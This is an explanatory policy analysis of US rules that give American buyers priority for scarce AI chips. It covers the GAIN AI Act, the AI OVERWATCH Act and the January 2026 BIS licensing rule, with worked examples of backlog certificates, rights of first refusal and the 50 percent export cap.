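# Enforcing priority for US buyers of scarce AI chips, and verifying which buyers are US companies

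## Why AI chips are rationed and what a priority rule asks of sellers

A priority rule for AI chips requires sellers to serve one class of buyers before another. The American versions put US buyers ahead of buyers in China and certain other countries, which vary between versions. Senators proposed such a rule in 2025, and the Commerce Department has had a narrower one in force since January 2026. Supporters argue that if factories cannot make enough chips for everyone who wants them, each chip sold to China leaves one fewer for US companies. Nvidia, the largest seller, has denied that its sales to China reduce the supply for US customers.

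### The path of a chip

An AI chip is a processor that carries out many multiplications and additions at once, which make up most of the computation in training or running a large AI model. The most common type is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. Buyers usually wire thousands together in a data centre and order them by the rack or by the building.

Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD design these chips and book manufacturing capacity well ahead at Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs. After TSMC forms the circuits in silicon, a step called advanced packaging joins the processor to stacks of very fast memory in a single module. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of this high-bandwidth memory. Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro build the modules into machines. Some machines go straight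 to a large customer, while others pass through distributors and resellers. The final owner is often a cloud provider, which rents out computing time to customers who may be in another country.

A priority rule can apply at any point on this path, and its effects depend on where it applies. Nvidia decides long before a chip is made which of its designs will use the foundry capacity it has booked, and a rule that affects that decision changes how many chips of each kind are made. A rule that applies only once a reseller has finished servers can only determine who gets them. The US Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), the main proposal for a priority rule, would make whoever applies for permission to export responsible for giving US buyers priority. The applicant could be Nvidia, a server maker or a reseller, and each keeps its own order book. A US company that has waited six months for machines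 from a server maker may therefore not appear in Nvidia's order book.

### Rationing without a rule

Chip sellers already ration their chips. When orders exceed output, a seller can let the price rise until enough buyers drop out, or hold the price and choose who waits. Customers know that a seller who holds the price controls the queue. Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation said this was why AI companies kept quiet about the GAIN AI Act. "They can move you to the back of the line," he said in Transformer's autumn 2025 article *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*. MacKenzie is an advocate describing what companies fear, and he named no customer that Nvidia had punished. Still, none of the major frontier AI developers had by then published a formal statement on the bill, which would have moved them up the queue. Even Anthropic had not, though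 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, openly supports export controls, and some observers think it can risk annoying Nvidia because it also uses Amazon's and Google's chips.

Under a priority rule, sellers would still manage the existing queue for chips, but they could no longer decide whether a buyer in a listed country goes ahead of a US buyer. The US Senate bill leaves the other decisions to sellers. It gives federal officials no authority to pick one US buyer over another, so a start-up that is behind a giant cloud company in the queue today would stay behind it.

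### The argument over scarcity

Much of the evidence for a shortage comes from sellers. In September 2025, as rumours spread that Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips had sold out, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared to confirm them on an earnings call and described start-ups scrambling for capacity. Transformer reported that Nvidia then qualified the remark by distinguishing chip sales from cloud rentals. Memory makers have been less ambiguous. Micron told investors in December 2025 that it had already agreed price and volume for all the high-bandwidth memory it would make in 2026. None of these statements provides a measured waiting time for US buyers, which is the figure required for a priority rule.

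Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, writes in Transformer that demand for Nvidia's chips has exceeded what TSMC could supply since 2022. He concludes that without export controls, China would have had more of the chips and everyone else, especially Americans, would have had fewer.

Nvidia answered in 2025 that the H20, a weaker chip it was selling to China, was a different product from the H100, H200 and Blackwell chips that its American customers buy, and that selling it did not affect the supply of anything else. Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, replied that the chips share components and factories, so Nvidia could make more Blackwells instead of H20s.

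Both sides can be right, depending on the H20's stage of production. An H20 already in a warehouse cannot be turned into a Blackwell, so selling it abroad deprives a US buyer only if that buyer wanted an H20. An H20 that TSMC has not yet started competes with Blackwells for wafers, packaging and memory, provided that those inputs are interchangeable and fully booked. Nvidia did not distinguish between the two cases in its public statement. Its defence also applies poorly to the H200, the class of chip the January 2026 rule covers, because Nvidia itself had included the H200 among the products it sells to Americans.

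The policy analyst Paul Triolo raised a different doubt, writing that waits of several months may be normal for advanced GPUs and that heavy demand for rented chips does not show that Nvidia has run short of new ones to sell. His point also matters for enforcement, because the GAIN AI Act counts an order as backlog only if the seller cannot fill it within "commercially standard" lead times. If nine months is standard across the industry, an order from a US buyer who has waited eight months would not yet count as backlog.

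By December 2026 Nvidia had said it accepted a form of priority. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the Senate Banking Committee that America should always have the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. He was referring only to the newest chips and did not endorse a particular rule. A seller could follow that principle and still ship last year's model to China while US orders for it went unfilled.

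### Licences, countries of concern and chip thresholds

An export licence is the US government's permission to send a controlled item abroad or to a restricted buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues these licences and enforces the export rules, which also apply outside the United States. Shipping controlled chips from Singapore to China is a re-export, and selling them between two firms inside Malaysia is an in-country transfer; either can need a licence. An ordinary sale from Nvidia to a company in Ohio normally needs none, so priority rules protect US buyers by attaching conditions to sales to foreign customers.

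Those conditions apply to sales to a "country of concern", which the texts define differently. The GAIN AI Act uses existing BIS lists of countries under a US arms embargo, a broader embargo or terrorism-related controls, and adds Hong Kong and Macau. Transformer described a version that also covered countries that host a military or intelligence base of a US adversary. The US Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), a later bill from the same lead sponsor, names China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and lets the Secretary of State add others from the arms-embargo list. Both Senate bills also cover a company located elsewhere if its ultimate parent, the company at the top of its chain of ownership, is headquartered in a listed country.

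Whether a chip needs a licence depends largely on its total processing performance, or TPP. To work it out, take the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, counting each multiplication and each addition as one operation, and multiply by the length in bits of the numbers it is handling:

TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length

If the chip has several modes, the highest result counts. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and multiplying 1,979 by 8 gives a TPP of about 15,800. A chip can usually do about twice as many operations when the numbers are half as long, so without multiplying by bit length, its score would depend on which mode the regulator picked. A second measure, performance density, divides TPP by the area of the silicon in square millimetres. It catches designs that split a powerful processor into smaller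 pieces, each below the TPP threshold.

| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | GAIN AI Act | AI OVERWATCH Act, April 2026 text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,370 | 4,000 | Covered | Covered |
| H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Covered | Covered, below the line for a ban |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 8,000 | Covered | Banned: BIS must refuse every licence |

The H20 shows how a chip can stay just under a public threshold. Its TPP is slightly below 2,400, one of the thresholds in the export rules, and its density is low enough to escape the next test down. The GAIN AI Act would still cover it, because the bill also applies to any data-centre chip with memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second or more. The AI OVERWATCH Act sets its ban threshold at a TPP of 21,000, between the H200 and the Blackwell generation. The threshold is much lower for chips that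 first went on sale after 1 January 2026, at 4,800 or less depending on density, so a newly designed chip with the H200's performance would be banned.

### From the Diffusion Rule to the 2027 defence bill

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in its last days in office. The rule sorted countries into tiers and capped the computing power that most of them could import. Nvidia attacked it as "doomer science fiction", and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would abandon it. President Trump also reversed a plan to block H20 sales to China after Nvidia's Jensen Huang lobbied him. The GAIN AI Act was a response to that reversal. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, led it, co-sponsored by Democrats Elizabeth Warren, Chuck Schumer and Chris Coons and Republicans Tom Cotton and Dave McCormick. Nvidia, the Semiconductor Industry Association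 and David Sacks, then the White House's lead on AI, lobbied against it. Sacks argued that keeping Chinese companies dependent on American chips mattered more than limiting sales. The Senate included the measure in the annual defence bill it passed in October 2025, but the final bill that December omitted it, after a lobbying campaign that Nvidia led and the White House backed, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

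In January 2026 BIS introduced a priority condition by regulation. It opened a path for H200-class sales to China but required exporters to certify that US buyers would not suffer, and it set a cap tied to 50 percent of US sales. On 30 April Banks again joined Warren to introduce a bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, which FDD Action (2026), a hawkish advocacy group, endorsed. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced a House version. In the committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation praised the bill for pairing congressional oversight with faster exports to allies. Banks got the bill into the Senate's defence package in July, as WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported. Beijing objected within days, and Chow (2026), in *Beijing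 denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, called the package a new escalation in the technology rivalry. By September Nvidia and AMD were pressing the White House to remove or soften the chip provisions, according to Mills (2026), in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*.

This time the lobbying fell short, at least in the House text. Lawmakers had learned of a relationship between Huang and a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer. US officials accuse the former executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Prosecutors have been examining whether Megaspeed helped to smuggle Nvidia products to China, and the company denies wrongdoing. Huang told senators that he had shared nothing sensitive. The US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) appeared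 on 8 December with the AI OVERWATCH Act, new duties on companies to track their chips, and the MATCH Act, which presses allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. According to Chris McGuire, a former Biden White House official cited in Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026), the bill would ban Blackwell exports to China for 18 months and make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. The April text set no end date for its ban. As of 9 December the bill was awaiting a House vote, and The Business Times expected Congress to pass the controls within days.

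The AI OVERWATCH Act is mainly a ban with congressional review. Chinese buyers could not get banned chips such as Blackwell, so US buyers would not need priority over them for those chips. One clause of the April text still deals with priority, for chips below the ban's threshold. Before approving a licence for those, BIS would have to certify to Congress that the sale will not harm the US defence industrial base, "including the availability of covered integrated circuits for United States persons" and of parts such as high-bandwidth memory. The GAIN AI Act had put that burden on the seller, while the later bill would put it on officials, who do not keep the sellers' order books.

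### What any such rule has to find out

To enforce a priority rule, someone must be able to establish who is waiting for chips, which of those buyers are American, and where exported and domestic chips end up.

The seller keeps the order book that records who is waiting, and has a reason to interpret it in its own favor. Orders are also weak evidence of need. Buyers who expect a shortage tend to order more than they want, or to place the same order with two suppliers and cancel one, so a long queue can overstate demand. A rule that counts only firm contracts understates demand, because it misses small companies that the seller turned away before they could sign.

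A company's nationality is hard to determine because it can be registered in Delaware, owned from Singapore and run its data centre in Johor. The GAIN AI Act gives priority to any "United States person", a legal category wider than "American-owned", while the licence requirement depends on where the buyer and its ultimate parent are located. A Delaware subsidiary of a Chinese group could plausibly qualify for priority and also trigger the licence requirement.

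Serving US buyers first achieves little if they then ship the servers abroad or rent them to the foreign customers who lost their place in the queue. Nvidia says it has built a monitoring technology, Fleet Intelligence, to help detect smuggling, but Huang told the senators that no company could stop smuggling alone. Location tracking would not reveal rentals, because the chips stay where the buyer said they would be.

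## How the GAIN AI Act's right of first refusal would work

The GAIN AI Act would have required a company to do two things before it could get a licence to sell data-centre chips to a buyer in a country of concern: offer the same chips to US persons, and certify that it was not late in filling any American customer's order. Congress never enacted the bill. Its sponsors rewrote it several times in the autumn of 2025, and many published objections apply only to some versions.

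Senators Banks and Warren filed an early version in September as an amendment to the defence bill. That version and a matching House amendment, U.S. Congress' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), would have made sellers disclose the price and quantity of each planned sale. The House amendment never reached a floor vote. On 9 October the Senate passed another version in a package of amendments that Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) called noncontroversial. Representatives John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi introduced H.R. 5885 in the House on 31 October, and Banks's group introduced its Senate companion, S. 3150, on 6 November. S. 3150 is the most detailed version.

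### From public notice to licence application

Under S. 3150, the US Senate bill, the seller publishes a notice before it applies for a licence. The notice offers US persons the chips that would otherwise go to a buyer in a country of concern, and the offer stays open for at least 15 business days. During that time, American companies can make inquiries and request all or some of the chips. Each company that makes a request then has 15 business days from its request to take "material steps" to complete the purchase. If it does, the seller must prefer it to the foreign buyer.

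The rest of the certificate concerns the seller's wider business. The seller must certify that:

- it has no current backlog of requests from US persons for the chip, or for a comparable one that uses a substantially similar production process, infrastructure or supply;
- it cannot reasonably foresee, from the material information it knows, that making and exporting the chips will cause such a backlog in the 12 months after the export, or reduce critical production capacity for US persons;
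- it is not giving foreign buyers better prices or terms than it gives US ones.

A request counts towards the backlog if the buyer has documented it and the seller has failed to fill it, or cannot fill it, within commercially standard lead times. The documentation can be a purchase order, an enforceable contract or another ordinary commercial format that gives quantity, price and delivery time.

BIS would have to deny any application that arrives without the certificate, and could still refuse one with a complete certificate for other reasons. The bill does not require BIS to check whether the certificate is true, and it leaves the penalties for false statements to regulations that BIS would have to write within 90 days of enactment. No clause delays the certificate requirement until those regulations exist, so for the first three months a seller would have to certify without guidance or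 hold back its application.

### A sale of 10,000 chips

Suppose an American chip designer agrees to sell 10,000 chips to a cloud company in Shenzhen and publishes its notice on Monday 1 March 2027. The window for requests closes on 22 March.

A data-centre operator in Texas requests 3,000 chips on 10 March. Two weeks later it signs a purchase order and pays a deposit. A start-up in Boston requests 400 on 15 March but has not yet raised the money. On 5 April, its last day to take a material step, it sends the seller a conditional loan offer from a bank. On 22 March, just before the request window closes, a company unknown to the seller requests all 10,000 chips. It does not take a material step by its deadline of 12 April.

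The Texas operator gets its 3,000 chips. The start-up gets its 400 only if a conditional loan offer counts as a material step, which the bill leaves to BIS guidance. The unknown company gets nothing, but its request has delayed the licence application by a week, and it loses nothing by making it. If it had been the only bidder, the delay would have been three weeks. On 13 April, six weeks after its notice, the seller can apply to export either 6,600 or 7,000 chips, depending on whether the start-up gets its 400. BIS then begins its own review. H.R. 5885 gives Americans 15 days to respond rather than 15 business days, which would save about a week.

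Suppose also that a hospital group in Arizona, which never saw the notice, ordered 50 of the seller's newest chips last year, and a packaging fault has made them a month late. If those chips use the same packaging line as the Shenzhen chips, the 50 are probably a backlog for a comparable product. In that case the seller cannot truthfully certify that it has no backlog, and it cannot export any of the Shenzhen chips, because the bill sets no minimum size for a backlog.

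The seller can fix this by finding 50 chips for Arizona, which is what the sponsors want. But a company with thousands of customers may have at least one late order on any given day. BIS could issue guidance that excuses trivial delays, though the words "no current backlog" leave it little room to do so.

### Why the backlog test matters more than the offer

The backlog test covers all of the seller's orders for comparable products, not just the lot offered under the right of first refusal. In a real shortage, some American orders are late, so the seller cannot make the certification, regardless of what happens during the notice period. If no American orders are late, Americans who have ordered are already getting their chips in the normal time. The offer then mainly helps companies that have not ordered, perhaps because the seller discouraged them.

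The right of first refusal helps US buyers least with chips that sellers design for China. US buyers might not request any of the H20s offered to them, and then only the backlog test would protect them. Because that test covers comparable products, a late Blackwell order could block an H20 sale if the two chips share enough of their production. Nvidia's argument that the H20 is a separate product would not be enough by itself to allow the sale.

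The test in S. 3150 also has a gap, because it counts only requests that the applicant itself has received. A distributor in Singapore with no American customers could apply to re-export Nvidia chips to China and truthfully report no backlog, even while Nvidia's own American customers were waiting. The distributor would still have to offer the chips to Americans and certify that it foresaw no loss of production capacity for them, but it would rely on its own information, and distributors know little about foundries' schedules. This manoeuvre is less likely to work under H.R. 5885, whose definition covers a request from any US person without specifying who received it. BIS could close the gap by also requiring a statement from the chip's designer.

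The seller's certificate could also be out of date by the time the chips ship. The seller certifies its backlog when it applies, and BIS may take months to decide. S. 3150 does not require a new certificate at shipment, so the seller could export the chips after American orders had started to run late.

### What an American buyer can see

To use a right of first refusal, a buyer normally needs to know what the other buyer has agreed to pay. The September text would have required a seller that had decided on a sale to a listed country to give notice of the price, quantity and other terms. BIS would have had to build a portal where Americans could read these details and submit requests, and BIS could have combined several small requests to match the full lot.

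S. 3150 has no portal, and its certification process may not force a seller to publicly disclose commercially sensitive information, including customer identities, contract terms, delivery schedules and prices. The process could still require a seller to disclose the chip's model and specifications. Quantity is not listed as protected, but a seller could argue that it is a contract term.

An American company could therefore learn from the notice that some chips were available, but it would have to ask the seller for enough information to bid. The bill restricts only public disclosure, so the seller could privately give the price and delivery date to companies that inquire, perhaps under a confidentiality agreement, and could show BIS the whole contract. However, the company would have to make both its inquiry and its request within the same 15 business days. If the seller takes ten of them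 to answer, the buyer has five left to decide. BIS would need to set a deadline for replies, and its duty to specify what information sellers must make available appears to give it the power to do so.

The buyer also has no way to know whether the private quote is fair. In principle, the certificate on equal terms protects the buyer, and BIS could compare the quote with the Shenzhen contract, but that is harder when the deals differ. The Shenzhen company is buying 10,000 chips and may be paying in advance, while the start-up wants 400 on credit. The bill does not settle whether an ordinary volume discount counts as an advantage for the foreign buyer.

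S. 3150 also omits the condition, found in September's version and in H.R. 5885, that an American accept the terms on offer. It requires only a request to buy some or all of the chips, so a company that offered half the price would literally qualify. BIS would presumably treat such an offer as made in bad faith, but the bill does not define bad faith.

| | September 2025 Senate amendment | H.R. 5885 | S. 3150 |
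|---|---|---|---|
| What the seller must reveal | Price, quantity and other terms | Whatever BIS requires | Whatever BIS requires, except confidential commercial information in public |
| Time for US requests | 15 business days | 15 days | 15 business days |
| What a US buyer must do | Request some or all of the chips on the stated terms | Request any quantity on the offered terms, then take material steps within 15 business days | Request some or all of the chips, then take material steps within 15 business days |
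| Backlog | Undefined | Documented requests unfilled within standard lead times | Documented requests unfilled within standard lead times |
| Forecast of harm to US buyers | No time limit | 12 months | 12 months |
| Chips not meant for data centres | Covered if powerful enough | Exempt | Exempt |
| Chips made only for internal use | Covered | Covered | Exempt from certification |
| BIS rules due after enactment | 90 days | 120 days | 90 days |

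### Serious, speculative and obstructive requests

The three American companies in the example requested a total of 13,400 chips. If all three had been able to pay, the seller would have had to choose among them, because both November-era bills bar federal officials from doing so. The seller could give all 10,000 chips to the unknown company and none to the Texas operator, because the bills give American buyers priority over the foreign buyer but don't rank them against each other. But if the operator had documented its request and the seller could not fill it within the standard lead time, the request would become a backlog and block the seller's next application.

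BIS would have to write rules on when an export may go ahead because an American buyer's request was not made in good faith or was not completed in time. At least three kinds of request would test those rules. A speculator might ask for chips to resell them at a profit. A company with a real need might place duplicate orders with several sellers. A rival chipmaker, or an AI developer that competes with the Shenzhen company, might ask only to stop the sale. A buyer that pays in full just to stop the sale would still pass the material-steps test, though it would at least bear the cost of the chips.

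A non-refundable deposit would deter most empty requests. BIS could also ask for proof of funds, a list of the buyer's other orders, and the address of a data centre with enough electricity to run the chips. Each of these demands is easier for a large cloud company to meet than for a start-up. Yet the Senate Banking Committee's *Statement by Senator Elizabeth Warren on Senate Passage of Landmark Bipartisan GAIN AI Act* lists small businesses and start-ups among the intended beneficiaries. A deposit that grows with the size of the request would be a reasonable compromise, since a request can hold up only as many chips as it covers.

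Sellers can spot a buyer with no money, but they cannot see orders placed with other sellers. A minor clause in the Act requires BIS to issue guidance on when an American company should tell BIS that it is exercising its right. If BIS asked for a copy of every request, it could find duplicates across sellers. Because the copies would be independent of the seller's records, BIS could also catch a seller that falsely certified that no American company had asked.

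The good-faith rule in S. 3150 covers only requests that answer the public notice, not purchase orders in the backlog. A seller can decline a purchase order, but the bill's test for a backlog is whether the seller has received a request and failed to fill it. On a literal reading, an obstructive company could ignore the notice and create a backlog by sending a purchase order it has no intention of paying for. BIS could address this in its guidance on what creates a backlog, but a careful drafter would have applied the good-faith test to both purchase orders and responses to the notice.

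The internal-use exemption raises a smaller problem. S. 3150 exempts chips "designed and manufactured exclusively for internal use" from the certificate requirement, but they still need a licence. The bill does not define "internal", so it is unclear whether the exemption covers the AI chips that Amazon and Google design for their own data centres, which outside customers such as Anthropic also use. The exemption also does not cover a chip company that sends its ordinary commercial products to its own laboratory in Shanghai, so the company would apparently have to offer those chips to Americans even if it never meant to sell them.

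### Which objections fit the text

John Neuffer (2025), president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, warned congressional leaders in a letter on 5 September that any American could halt exports indefinitely "by signaling an interest in procurement". He also warned that normal production time might count as a backlog and that sellers would have to publish confidential prices and customer information. He concluded that companies would find it virtually impossible to certify.

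His argument about backlogs was strong when he made it, because the September amendment did not define the term. The later bills require documents and allow for standard lead times. They also give American bidders a deadline, so an expression of interest alone no longer stops a sale. His warning about publishing prices was also fair, and it still partly applies to H.R. 5885, which lacks the confidentiality clause. His overall conclusion remains plausible for a large seller, because one late order is enough to block the certificate.

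Neuffer also objected that the bill would reach gaming consoles and extend licence requirements to more than 140 new countries. The September amendment did require licences for advanced chips going to any country not exempted by one of three BIS lists, although sellers had to give Americans priority only over buyers in embargoed countries and in countries hosting embargoed countries' bases. Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Jim Banks' AI Chip Legislation Opens Rift Between China Hawks, Industry Leaders* (2025) records Banks saying that month that the bill would not restrict exports to allies, but that was certain only for allies on the exempt lists. Both later bills limit the new licence requirement to buyers with ties to listed countries and exclude chips that are not for data centres. American Action Forum's *The GAIN AI Act in Context* repeats the console objection and describes a domestic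 "quota", but neither later bill covers consoles, and none of the texts sets a quota.

According to Baker Botts' *"America First" for AI Chips*, the version that the Senate passed in October would also have required sellers to certify that foreign buyers would not use the chips to compete with US persons outside the buyers' home markets. A seller cannot tell from its own order book whether a cloud company in Shenzhen will take on a customer in Jakarta next year. Critics had attacked this requirement in September, and S. 3150 dropped it.

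Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (December 2025), published after both bills, argues that foreign buyers will offer less if a US buyer can take the deal at the last minute, and that foreign chipmakers will exploit the required disclosures in their own negotiations. The disclosure argument is weak against S. 3150, which has a confidentiality clause that the article does not mention. Rivals would learn from the notice that a deal was pending, but not the price or the customer.

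The argument about last-minute loss applies to every version. A Chinese company that negotiates for months and then loses its chips has a reason to try Huawei next time. The harm to American sellers depends on supply. In a shortage, an American buyer replaces the Chinese one, and the seller loses only the difference in price. When chips are plentiful, few American buyers claim them, and the main harm is a delay of several weeks. Brookings does not estimate the effect on prices.

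Brookings also warns that regulators will judge a seller's 12-month forecast with hindsight. S. 3150 partly protects sellers by judging the forecast on what they could reasonably foresee from the information they had at the time. For example, a foundry fire six months later would not make an honest forecast false. The September text had neither this reasonableness test nor a time limit. However, S. 3150 has no similar protection for the current backlog. If American orders are already late because of a supplier, the seller cannot certify, even though it did nothing wrong.

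The forecast would probably be easiest to check against the seller's statements to investors, which S. 3150 expressly counts as information known to the seller. An executive who told shareholders that a chip was sold out would find it hard to claim to BIS that a shortage was unforeseeable. Sellers could respond by quoting longer delivery times, since an order counts as late only if it takes longer than a standard lead time. Brookings has the opposite concern, that regulators could set a shorter standard than a cautious company would.

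In CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI Chipmakers*, trade lawyer Thomas Howell calls the bill protectionism aimed at a shortage that does not exist. He cites Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who said in July 2025 that there were more than enough chips for the next couple of years. Howell also argues that licensing paperwork could delay deliveries to American customers. Under S. 3150, any such delay would be indirect, because the new licence requirement does not apply to ordinary domestic sales. His charge of protectionism is partly about the bill's purpose. The bill would ration some chips that other rules let China buy, and its sponsors say openly that they want American companies served first.

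Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) and the think tank American Compass answered the claim of ample supply in a joint letter on 9 September. They cited reports that in late 2024 Nvidia's Blackwell chips were booked about 12 months ahead, and forecasts that advanced packaging would remain a bottleneck through 2028. They added that if chips were plentiful, sellers could meet American demand and then export freely, so the certificate should not be difficult for them.

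Brookings offers evidence that the shortage is of power or space rather than chips. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October 2025 that this had been her company's problem, and Amazon's chief executive, Andrew Jassy, said that power might be the bottleneck. Both companies donate to Brookings, which discloses this, and both would gain priority as chip buyers under the bill. If American data centres cannot power more chips, their owners have little reason to claim the chips on offer, and exports can proceed. The supporters' answer therefore also addresses this objection to the right of first refusal, but it works less well for the backlog test, because a seller with ample stock of one chip can still be late delivering another that uses the same packaging line.

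## The rule in force: proving that sales to China do not delay US buyers

The priority rule that BIS put into force on 15 January 2026 works through the seller's application for an export licence and gives US buyers no right to claim a chip. A company that wants to sell H200-class chips to China must certify that the sale will not delay its US customers or take foundry capacity from them. It must also show that China will get no more than half as much of the product as the United States has received.

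Until then, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had presumed it would refuse such sales. President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, and BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption with case-by-case review for sellers that provide the certificate. BIS can still refuse a seller that meets every condition, and the old presumption still applies to sellers that do not.

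### Which chips and which sales qualify

A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well below both limits. BIS's other example, AMD's MI325X, has a TPP of about 20,900 by AMD's published figures, so BIS appears to have set the TPP limit just above that figure. Nvidia's Blackwell chips exceed both limits.

The chips must be shipped from the United States, even though TSMC makes them in Taiwan. BIS still applies a presumption of denial to shipments from anywhere else and to sales to Chinese companies' data centres outside China. Routing the chips through the United States allows an independent American laboratory to test a sample from each shipment, although it checks only the chips' performance, not the supply claims. This route also allows the US government to collect a 25 percent tariff on the chips' value,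 according to AiSeek's *US approves New Matrix for H200 chips* (2026).

S. 3150, the Senate's GAIN AI bill, leaves a gap for a distributor in Singapore with no American customers. The January rule also narrows that gap by requiring export from the United States. That distributor cannot apply on these terms, though a distributor in California still could.

### What the seller certifies about delay

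The seller must certify, with supporting data, that US supplies of the product are sufficient. It must also certify that it will not fill the Chinese order if that would cause "any delay" to existing or new US orders, allowing for normal lead times. The rule protects only orders from customers in the United States for use there, so a Texas company's order for its data centre in Norway is not protected.

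The certificate covers US orders for any of the seller's "advanced-node integrated circuits". For processors, the export rules define these roughly as chips made with 16-nanometre or finer technology, which includes most current laptop and server processors. AMD therefore could not sell MI325X chips to China if the sale would delay a US order for its laptop processors. The GAIN AI Act's backlog test, by contrast, covers only comparable products.

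The January rule is much easier on sellers in another respect. Under S. 3150, a late American order for a comparable chip blocks the licence whatever the reason for the delay, whereas under the January rule it does so only if the export causes the delay. The Arizona hospital group's 50 late chips would therefore not block the Shenzhen sale, provided that the export would not make them any later. This avoids one trivial late order stopping a large sale, but BIS has to establish why an order is late, which is harder than establishing that it is late.

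The rule also handles timing better than S. 3150, which tests the backlog only when the seller applies for a licence. Suppose a seller gets a licence for 75,000 chips in March and ships 25,000 in April. In June, its US orders start to slip because it is short of parts that the Chinese order also uses. Under the rule, the seller must then hold back the other 50,000 chips until it has caught up on its US orders. However, the seller itself decides whether a shipment would cause a delay, and it has a financial incentive to ship.

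BIS will also consider an application if the seller promises to provide the certificate after applying but before export. That certificate would use more recent data, but BIS would have to decide on the licence without seeing it.

American buyers have no role in this process. The rule requires no public notice of a pending sale to China, so a start-up waiting for chips would not learn of one through the rule, and it has no formal way to object. The rule also does not define what counts as an order, so a seller could avoid late orders by declining those it cannot fill on time. The GAIN bills at least list the documents that count as a request.

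### Testing the claim about foundry capacity

The seller must also certify that it will not divert foundry capacity that "would otherwise be used" to make similar or more advanced chips for US users. Shipping records cannot prove this directly, because it depends on what would have happened without the Chinese order.

A seller might plan to start 10,000 silicon wafers a month, 9,000 for its newest chips and 1,000 for an H200-class chip. After winning Chinese orders, it might start 8,500 and 1,500 instead. If US customers are waiting for the newest chips, it has diverted 500 wafers a month.

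Now suppose that the seller keeps the 9,000 and buys 500 extra wafers from the foundry for China. It has cut nothing from its plan, so the certificate looks true. But the Chinese sale may still have taken chips from US users. It did if the seller would have ordered the extra wafers anyway and had enough packaging and memory to turn them into the newest chips, and if American customers would have bought those chips.

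Several kinds of record would help BIS to judge:

- The seller's production plans from before the Chinese order give a baseline to compare with what it actually made.
- Wafer start dates show which chips were already in production before Trump's announcement. Those are unlikely to have displaced anything, unless the seller was building stock in the hope of a policy change.
- Foundry records show whether suitable production lines had spare capacity or a queue.
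- The seller's US order book, with a reason for each delay, separates customers who lack chips from customers who lack electricity or cooling.

The claim that sales to China do not delay US buyers would be strongest if every chip for China came from finished stock that US buyers had declined, or if the foundry had idle production lines. The clearest evidence against it would be a fall in wafers for the newest chips and a matching rise for the H200, while US orders ran late because of a wafer shortage. Nvidia's H200 and Blackwell chips use closely related TSMC processes, so the company would need specific evidence to show that they do not compete for manufacturing capacity.

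A seller cannot supply all of this evidence itself, because the certificate covers capacity for any company's chips, including those of the applicant's rivals. Wafers that Nvidia uses for China might otherwise have gone to AMD or Apple, and TSMC would know much more about that than Nvidia. BIS could ask TSMC for a statement, but the rule does not require one.

The capacity certificate also leaves out high-bandwidth memory, because making it is not foundry work in the usual sense. The H200 and Blackwell use the same generation of this memory, so a seller could use scarce memory for a Chinese order and still truthfully certify that it had diverted no foundry capacity. The seller would break its promise about delay only if an American order ran late as a result.

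### The 50 percent cap

The cap is easier to check because it compares two totals:

TPP exported to China and Macau ≤ 0.5 × TPP shipped for end use in the United States

Both totals are for the same product. The US total runs from the product's first commercial shipment in the United States to the date of the licence application.

Suppose a seller has shipped 400,000 H200s to US customers. At a TPP of 15,800 each, their total TPP is 6.32 billion. Half of that is 3.16 billion, the TPP of 200,000 H200s.

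If 100,000 of the 400,000 later left the country, only 300,000 were really for use in the United States, and the true cap was 150,000. A seller that had exported 200,000 would have exceeded it by a third. The result is worse if the missing chips went to China:

| | All 400,000 stay in the US | 100,000 go to a third country | 100,000 go to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips left in the US | 400,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
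| True cap | 200,000 | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| Chips in China after 200,000 licensed exports | 200,000 | 200,000 | 300,000 |
| China's total as a share of the US total | 50% | 67% | 100% |

A seller might dispute the lower cap. The text counts chips "shipped" for end use in the United States, and that could mean the buyer's declared purpose on the day of shipment. On that reading, chips still count if the buyer changed its mind a year later. Chips that the buyer always meant to send abroad should not count, but the seller may have had no way of knowing the buyer's intent.

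The cap does little to protect US buyers who are waiting now, because it is based on total shipments over the product's whole life. A seller that shipped 400,000 H200s to US buyers by the end of 2025 could send its next 200,000 to China without selling another one in the United States. Only the certificates on delay and foundry capacity could prevent this.

The cap is strict, however, on chips that a seller designs only for China. Such a chip has no US shipments, so a cap of half of US shipments allows none to go to China. The GAIN AI Act's right of first refusal is weakest for these same chips.

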